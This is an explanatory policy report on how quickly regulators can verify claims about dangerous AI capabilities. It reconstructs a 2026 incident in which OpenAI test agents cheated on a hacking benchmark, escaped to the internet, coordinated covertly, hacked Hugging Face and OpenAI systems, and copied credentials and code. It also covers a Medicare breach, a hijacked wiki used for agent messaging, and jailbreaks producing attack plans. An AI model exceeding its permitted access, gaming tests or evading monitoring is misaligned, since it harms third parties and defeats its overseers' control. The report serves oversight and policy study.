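# Whether regulators can investigate and verify claims of dangerous AI capabilities quickly enough to matter

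## What regulators are asked to check, and what counts as fast enough

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, programming and answering scientific questions. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Most people use them as chatbots, which answer and then wait for the next message. Developers (the companies that train the models, called "providers" in EU law) also run them as AI agents, which carry out a task by taking many actions with software tools, such as running code or sending requests to other computers, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that gives bad advice, an agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output.

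A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A model with such a capability may never hurt anyone, because developers add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests and putting filters around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop a biological weapon.

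Developers, their employees, outside researchers and officials make claims that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. A regulator that hears such a claim has to work out whether it is true, often while the model is still running, and then decide whether to step in. To matter, it has to do both soon enough to change what happens.

### Who does the checking

Several kinds of bodies do this work, and some are not regulators in the ordinary sense. In the European Union, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). It has had powers to investigate and fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Member states share enforcement of the Act with the Commission, an arrangement that Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes as a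 hybrid.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. By November 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST, its parent body, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the center concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

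The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader job, policing unfair or deceptive business conduct, so it can investigate what companies say about their AI models. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) warns companies that if they tell the public a model is secure, investigators can compare that statement with what engineers and internal tests showed. State attorneys general can do much the same under consumer protection, privacy and data security laws, even in a state with no AI statute.

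The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside government, tests models and informs ministers but leaves enforcement to others. It is less clear who is responsible for enforcement. *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (Computer Weekly, 2026), an account of a parliamentary hearing, reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits that touch AI and none works only on AI. The three regulators that gave evidence at the hearing had no power to approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, and much of their enforcement starts only after something has gone wrong.

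### Four things to verify

It is easiest, at least in principle, to show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one good demonstration settles the matter. If a tester gets the model to break into a realistic copy of a company network, then the model can break into that kind of network, and no number of failed attempts elsewhere undoes the result. (Whether it could manage the same against alert defenders is a further question, and developers will raise it.)

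Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task, or because the testers wrote a clumsy prompt or gave it poor tools or too little computing time. Elicitation is the specialist term for getting a model to show its full ability, and a sceptic can always ask whether the testers did enough of it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before release. The AI Security Institute has written that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

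The methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are unfinished. One common approach is to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US guidance on how to do this well, was still a first public draft on 24 November 2026 and is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

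A regulator may also have to verify that safeguards hold against every attempt to get round them. A single jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block) refutes that claim, at least in part, and can be found quickly. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, posed as would-be attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. Confirming a fix takes longer than finding a jailbreak, because after the developer says it has closed one route, somebody has to look for others.

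After an incident such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use, investigators have to establish which model acted, who set it running, what it reached, and who knew and when. For this they need logs, internal messages and testimony. Laboratory tests can help with some of these questions, but they cannot show what people knew. A well-documented incident can also settle a capability claim without any test. For example, logs showing that an agent broke into a live system unaided would leave little doubt that it can do so.

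### Response time as a sum

Response time runs from the start of a dangerous event to the moment an authority's action stops it, and it consists of six delays.

| Delay | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the dangerous event begins | somebody, usually at the developer or the victim, realises that something is wrong |
| Reporting | somebody realises | an authority with power to act learns of it |
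| Obtaining evidence | the authority learns of it | the authority has the logs, documents or access to the model that it needs |
| Testing | the authority has access | investigators have a result they trust |
| Deciding | the result is in | the authority issues an order, or chooses to leave the model alone |
| Stopping | the order goes out | the dangerous activity actually ends |

If the steps follow one another, the response time R is the plain sum:

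R = noticing + reporting + obtaining evidence + testing + deciding + stopping

Let H be the time from the start of the event until the harm becomes serious or irreversible. The authority contains the event only if R is smaller than H.

Real investigations rarely follow these steps one at a time. A regulator can test the public version of a model while it waits for internal documents, so the two steps together take only as long as the longer one. It can also skip steps. If a victim goes straight to the regulator, it doesn't have to wait for the developer's report, and a regulator with the power to impose interim measures (temporary orders for urgent cases) can order a halt before anyone has tested anything.

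Skipping the test can lead a regulator to act on too little evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. In a single investigation, a regulator can raise a false alarm, restricting a model that is safe enough and taking a useful product from people who have done nothing wrong, or it can miss a danger and leave an unsafe model unrestricted. Shortening R by cutting out evidence tends to produce more false alarms, and a regulator that has raised several may find its next order harder to defend.

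If noticing alone takes longer than H, the event is over before the authority can begin, however strong its legal powers. Saving a day on a short step hardly matters when another step takes a month. It therefore makes sense to ask which delay a proposed reform shortens and whether that delay is the longest.

H varies widely, and investigators seldom know it in advance. An agent that copies data out of a network may finish in hours. A person using a model to develop a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which leaves more time if anyone is watching. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, becomes irreversible almost at once. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Whatever CAISI found, it could not have recalled the copies that people had already downloaded.

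Regulators sometimes have to check a claim before any incident has occurred, for example when an employee says that an unreleased model could help to build a weapon. The deadline is then the model's release, or the first internal use that could do damage outside the company, and the regulator may not know either date.

### In time for what?

A regulator can act "in time" in three senses. It can act before the harm is done, which is the containment condition above. It can act before the same model, or the same practice at the same company, causes a second incident. Or it can produce its findings before the next generation of models arrives, while the findings still describe something in use.

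Suppose an agent in a developer's internal test breaks into a hospital supplier's network at 2 a.m. on a Monday and copies the patient records by 8 a.m. The developer notices after two days and takes three more to tell the regulator. The regulator needs 14 days to get the logs, 20 to test the model, seven to decide and one to have its order carried out. The order forbids further tests of that kind without an outside check. R is 47 days and H was six hours, so the investigation comes too late to contain the breach.

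But the developer had planned another round of the same tests for day 90. The order arrived six weeks before then, and a second supplier kept its records. By that measure the investigation was successful and fairly valuable.

If the regulator skips the evidence and the testing, it can decide in a day and have the tests stopped a day later. R falls to seven days, but that still doesn't help the first hospital supplier, because the two days before anyone noticed were already too long. Only something able to act within the six hours, such as the developer's own monitoring, could have helped. The faster order matters if the next round of tests is due on day ten. If it is due on day 90, the regulator has accepted a greater risk of a false alarm and gained no protection against that second round.

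Whether the slower investigation finishes in time to affect the next generation of models depends on the developer's schedule and the wording of the order. If a successor enters internal testing on day 40 and the order comes a week later, the order would still apply to the successor if it covered the testing practice, but not if it named only the old model.

Findings about a particular model become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. According to Kornbluh, the evaluation organisation METR had found by the end of November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. This is mainly a problem for findings that a model lacks a capability, which are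 weak evidence about its successor, while a capability found in one model will usually be present in the next.

### The pacing problem, and what AI adds to it

The worry that law moves too slowly for technology is much older than frontier models. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the "pacing problem" when a technology moves faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the problem. Marchant's own chapter argues that the gap is widening because science and technology are speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower over recent decades.

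Marchant also argues that lawmakers write statutes as if circumstances will not change. For example, the US Congress tied clean air deadlines to a particular ozone standard and did not allow for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating the standard. He also discusses nanotechnology in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), recalling that 15 years earlier some people insisted that only binding law could govern the field. In 2021, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

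*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that law can adapt through its ordinary processes, since courts reinterpret old rules and legislatures amend them. It grants, however, that very different AI systems would bring the pacing problem back. Most experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, sided with Marchant, with 81% thinking it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. One respondent objected that the lag is "an old argument and not universally true".

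That objection is partly right, because the pacing problem is mainly about making rules, and investigators apply existing ones. The FTC can pursue a false statement about a model's security without an AI statute, and the AI Office already has its powers. So a government can close the gap Marchant describes and still spend 47 days on an incident that lasted six hours.

Legislators could take years to respond to nanotechnology, but an AI agent can finish a task within hours. *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (ASU Future of Being Human, 2025) tests established methods of technology oversight against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. The methods require time to think and a willingness to share information, while events in the scenario happen at machine speed and in secret. The scenario is imagined, but agents are already in use, and the United Nations University now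 treats whether institutions can respond quickly enough as a present question. It cites a rise of more than 55% in AI safety incidents in 2025, though better reporting could account for part of that rise.

The other addition concerns evidence. After an agent incident, much of the record is on the servers of the company under investigation, whereas inspectors can examine a collapsed bridge directly. If the model is internal, outsiders can't even try it without the company's help. In September 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with outside researchers, were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which the companies' agents had done things nobody asked for. A company also has some control over what it records and in what form. The National Law Review article recommends that AI companies conduct risk assessments under legal privilege, which can shield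 work done with lawyers from disclosure.

Developers who hold the evidence may not understand it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that even developers are very uncertain about future AI risks. A regulator may wait weeks for logs from a company that is still using them to work out what its model did.

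## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, date by date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public record of this incident is more detailed than that of any other of its kind. Both companies published timelines, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the times of many events to the minute (all times here are in UTC). These records make it possible to measure several of the delays that add up to the response time.

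The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, drove most of what followed. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI had never seen a model solve 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents began looking for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face.

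### Early signs, May to July

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw some of the unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the messages or understand what they meant.

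The second sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service the day before, and they kept using them for another week.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded that service and it went down. Investigators looked into the outage on 5 July, found signs of an administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. They rebuilt it within hours, closed the weakness they knew about and told the software's vendor. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

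### The break-in and its scale

The first confirmed breach of Hugging Face came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when an agent obtained internal credentials from one of its servers. By 16:07 agents were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from control of a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded private source code just before 01:00 on Monday 13 July.

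*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. It starts two days before the breach because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most of them never joined in.

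The damage was serious but more limited than the access would have allowed. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, collected credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and copied four private code repositories. They also put some private data into public datasets. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to relate to the test and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets that users download, and verified that its published software packages were clean.

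Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it ran the command only as a simulation. Fortune also reported this. With the same access and different instructions, agents could presumably have deleted a great deal.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that agents also used four accounts on other services during the intrusion. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

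### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company writes that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a date of about Monday 13 July. If so, detection came about two days after the first breach. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring for the detection, and says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that a serious signal did not reach a responder that quickly over the weekend of the intrusion.

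Hugging Face's investigators then used AI to work through the log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when they would usually have needed days. They lost some time at the start because the safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the matter to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was.

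OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its disclosure, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August. 17 July is the better date because it comes from the technical report, which is later and more detailed.

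At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Agents in the same series of tests were by then breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and this set off the alert, not the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of more of the company's servers.

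The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems, and that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July. It stopped all remaining training and use of the model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version it had overlooked.

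| Date (2026) | Event | Days from first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity | −46 |
| 27 June | Alert at OpenAI; on-call staff let the test run continue | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds signs of a compromised internal service and takes it offline | −6 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | −3 |
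| 11 July | First confirmed breach of Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Last recorded action in the intrusion | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 6 |
| 19 July | Alert at OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 10 |
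| 26 August | News of the first EU information requests | 46 |
| 14 October | News of EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 |
| 6 December | Formal EU proceedings still in preparation | 148 |

### The public bodies

The AI Office could not have ordered anything in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, 20 days after the last recorded action. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. In the United States, Schneier asked on 3 August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

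The Commission's first formal step under the AI Act was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies, as Borak reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and left out some developers with whom it was already in close contact. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI received a request.

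On 14 October, a Euronews report revealed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations might open that month or be delayed until January.

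Those 148 days matter for whether an authority can act before the next incident or the next model. On the day the first requests became known, OpenAI was already describing the safeguards it planned for its next model, Astra. It would be unfair to treat the 148 days as the Commission's response time to the intrusion, which had ended by August.

### Would a faster regulator have helped?

A regulator almost certainly could not have acted in time to protect Hugging Face. Even if the company had called a regulator as soon as it saw the intruder on 13 July, and the regulator had been ready to issue an order within a minute, there would have been nobody to address it to. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could name the source until 20 July, nine days after the breach. The agents had finished copying the private source code 44 hours after the breach, and had taken some private data before that. In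 the containment condition, H was therefore under two days, while R for any order to OpenAI would have been at least nine days.

Hugging Face deserves some credit for removing the intruder and locking it out, but perhaps less than the phrase "detected and stopped" implies, because the attack was already fading. Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction shows the agents' messaging peaking on Saturday 11 July and their activity against Hugging Face dropping significantly by Sunday morning. The researchers link the drop partly to test runs ending, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, and partly to the agents finding nothing useful for cheating.

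Locking the agents out of one company didn't stop them. OpenAI's tests ran for another six days and ended with the break-in at OpenAI. An authority that had known the source on 13 July could have had the tests halted, which would have prevented that break-in and removed the risk to other companies in the meantime. The two firms held matching evidence but did not compare it until 20 July, and then only because OpenAI wanted some credentials cancelled. A public body with access to both companies' incident files might have made the connection sooner and saved a modest amount of time.

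Acting on the early signs could have achieved far more. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and the 5 July finding came five days and nine hours before it. No authority is known to have heard of either at the time. If one had been told on 5 July, it would have needed to understand the problem and keep the tests switched off within five days, whereas the first EU requests became known 46 days after the breach.

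A halt alone would not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI halted its cybersecurity tests for about two days in early July and repaired the weakness it had found, but the agents then found another. Someone had to recognise that the agents would keep trying, and keep the tests suspended until the agents could no longer get out or no longer tried to.

### Was the developer the bottleneck?

The same dates can also be read as mainly about OpenAI's monitoring, with regulators largely irrelevant, and the figures support much of that reading. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in about two days. OpenAI, which ran the agents and held their logs, took more than eight days after the breach to notice, and eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. It noticed then because the agents attacked its own servers. Without that attack, the 19 July alert would not have gone off, and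 the source of the intrusion might not have been identified until Hugging Face followed up the server address in its files.

OpenAI largely accepts this. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". The company had invested in tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

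That claim is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI studied the incident while developing its current monitoring, so the monitoring will look good on that case. It is much harder to say how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

"Failure to notice" also describes only part of what went wrong, the period from 8 to 19 July. In late May, a team saw the forbidden internet access, but the people who needed to know did not learn what it meant. On 27 June, responders saw the activity, correctly traced it to the test and let the test continue. In the response-time sum, these were delays in reporting and deciding, and they happened inside the company. A better alarm would have done little on 27 June, because an alarm had already alerted the responders.

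OpenAI has since changed the rule for that decision as well. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The 27 June alert was genuine, so under the new rule it should have led to a pause if someone had classed it as severe enough.

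## How and when regulators are told

As far as anyone knows, no public authority heard about the early signs of trouble at OpenAI between May and early July 2026, and it is doubtful that any law required the company to report them. An authority may learn of a danger from the developer, through a required or voluntary report, or from the victim, an employee, an outside researcher or the press.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim went to the authorities first, though it could not say whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later reported the incident to the AI Office, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) confirms. The exact date is not public. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI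 connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so if the official was right, it notified the Commission on one of those two days.

That is a reporting delay of about a day, which is very good. It did not help Hugging Face, because the agents' last recorded action there was a week earlier. The AI Office also judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

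### The deadlines

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since adopted their own, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

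| Rule | Status | What it covers | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Serious incidents" with the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
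| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Deaths | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
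| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

Providers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code sets specific time limits for reporting "without undue delay". The limits in the table come from a law firm's summary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Each limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for the two-day limit. A reasonable suspicion, rather than proof, that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

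California's SB 53, as copied in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. A developer could argue that the 15 days begin only once it has concluded that the event meets the legal definition, however long that takes.

The 24-hour limit applies only to a critical safety incident that could soon kill or badly injure someone. Most kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already been harmed, so a dangerous event that has hurt nobody yet will often fall outside the limit. When the limit applies, the developer must tell whichever police or public safety agency is appropriate for the incident.

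These deadlines don't shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, but the differences between them can matter a good deal once someone has noticed. OpenAI found signs of a compromised internal service on 5 July. If this had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July and a five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the first confirmed breach of Hugging Face on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, after OpenAI's own responders had worked out what had happened.

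An authority would still have had only one to three days to understand the report and act on it. It is also a large assumption that the rules would have required a report, because their definitions exclude most of what happened in 2026.

### What counts as an incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face intrusion against the state laws within days of OpenAI's announcement. The three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, and it has four categories:

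- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

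SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena break it into three conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, because they slipped past restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means they could find. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence from August is mixed. Many agents wrote openly about their actions, which suggests they were not hiding them, but handing in a stolen solution as one's own work is deceptive in the ordinary sense.

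The condition about testing is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think that increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm, and this incident was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists the kinds of conduct that could lead to disaster, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. That makes the question closer than Arnold and Llerena suggest, though a company that preferred not to report would still have a respectable argument. Fischer and Presta, writing four months later, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly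 met the definition.

The state laws' reporting requirements are circular. Governments want reports because they lack facts, such as whether agents deceived their developer or whether an incident shows that catastrophic risk has increased. Establishing these facts requires an investigation, but a developer has to report only after it has established them itself. SB 53 also requires the report to include the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer that is unsure therefore has nothing to file, and it can stay unsure by not investigating closely.

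The categories based on injury don't have this problem, but if a model has contributed to the deaths of more than 50 people, the government will probably already have heard about it.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much officials could learn from an event. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that point to advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Whether an event is unexpected is also a matter of judgement, and companies will disagree. But a company can tell on the first day that it is surprised, whereas it may need weeks to establish deception. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the authority to adjust the list as they learn which events matter.

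#### The European definition

European law is written more broadly but isn't much clearer. Fischer and Presta list what the AI Act counts as a serious incident: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The intrusion arguably fits none of these. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

Lawyers disagree about whether the case was reportable under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that it was, but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it likely falls outside the reporting rules, since the Act exempts research before a model reaches the market and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. However, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which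 complicates this argument. The Code of Practice also supports reporting, since act legal describes its reporting commitments as covering a model's entire life. A company that has signed the Code may therefore have promised to report incidents that the Act doesn't require it to report.

### Notices that came late

The Australian Medicare case shows how delays accumulate. OpenAI had asked one of its agents to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and took both public and non-public data. The breach happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in UTC, so published accounts differ by a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

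OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 to report it.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the email went to an inbox for public security tips, which staff checked once a day. They saw it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began validating it on the Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after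 the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) put the delay at nearly three months. For most of that time OpenAI did not know about the breach, so its failure then was in monitoring. The month after 12 August is harder to excuse. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

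If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had to report it by 17 August. That report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and a report under SB 53 would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither rule requires a developer to tell a foreign government that an agent has entered that government's systems. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share information with other countries if they have a confidentiality agreement. With such an agreement, the Commission could at least pass the information to the Australian government.

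Australia also sets a much stricter deadline for operators of critical infrastructure, who must report a critical cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, according to guidance from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre. That puts the duty on the victim, who may not know that anything has happened. The guidance also defines an incident as critical only if it significantly affects the asset's availability, so an incident in which an agent copies data but leaves everything running would not count.

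#### The German wiki, RubyGems and Gemini

Outside researchers exposed the next case. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, though its leaders had known for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The company has since filed a report with the Commission, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

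It is also unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing, nobody has shown measurable harm, and the Code's categories have no obvious place for unintended agent behavior that causes no damage. Yet the Hugging Face intrusion began with similar early signs, which a rule that applies only after damage would miss.

The AI Office sometimes knows about an incident without having a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission knew of a further incident, called "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, although the headline presents the missing report as a breach of the rules. Learning of an incident informally rather than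 through a formal report makes little difference to how quickly the AI Office can respond, but a formal report commits the company to a written account that investigators can later compare with the evidence.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It is unclear whether Google had privately told any authority before then.

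### A short notice first
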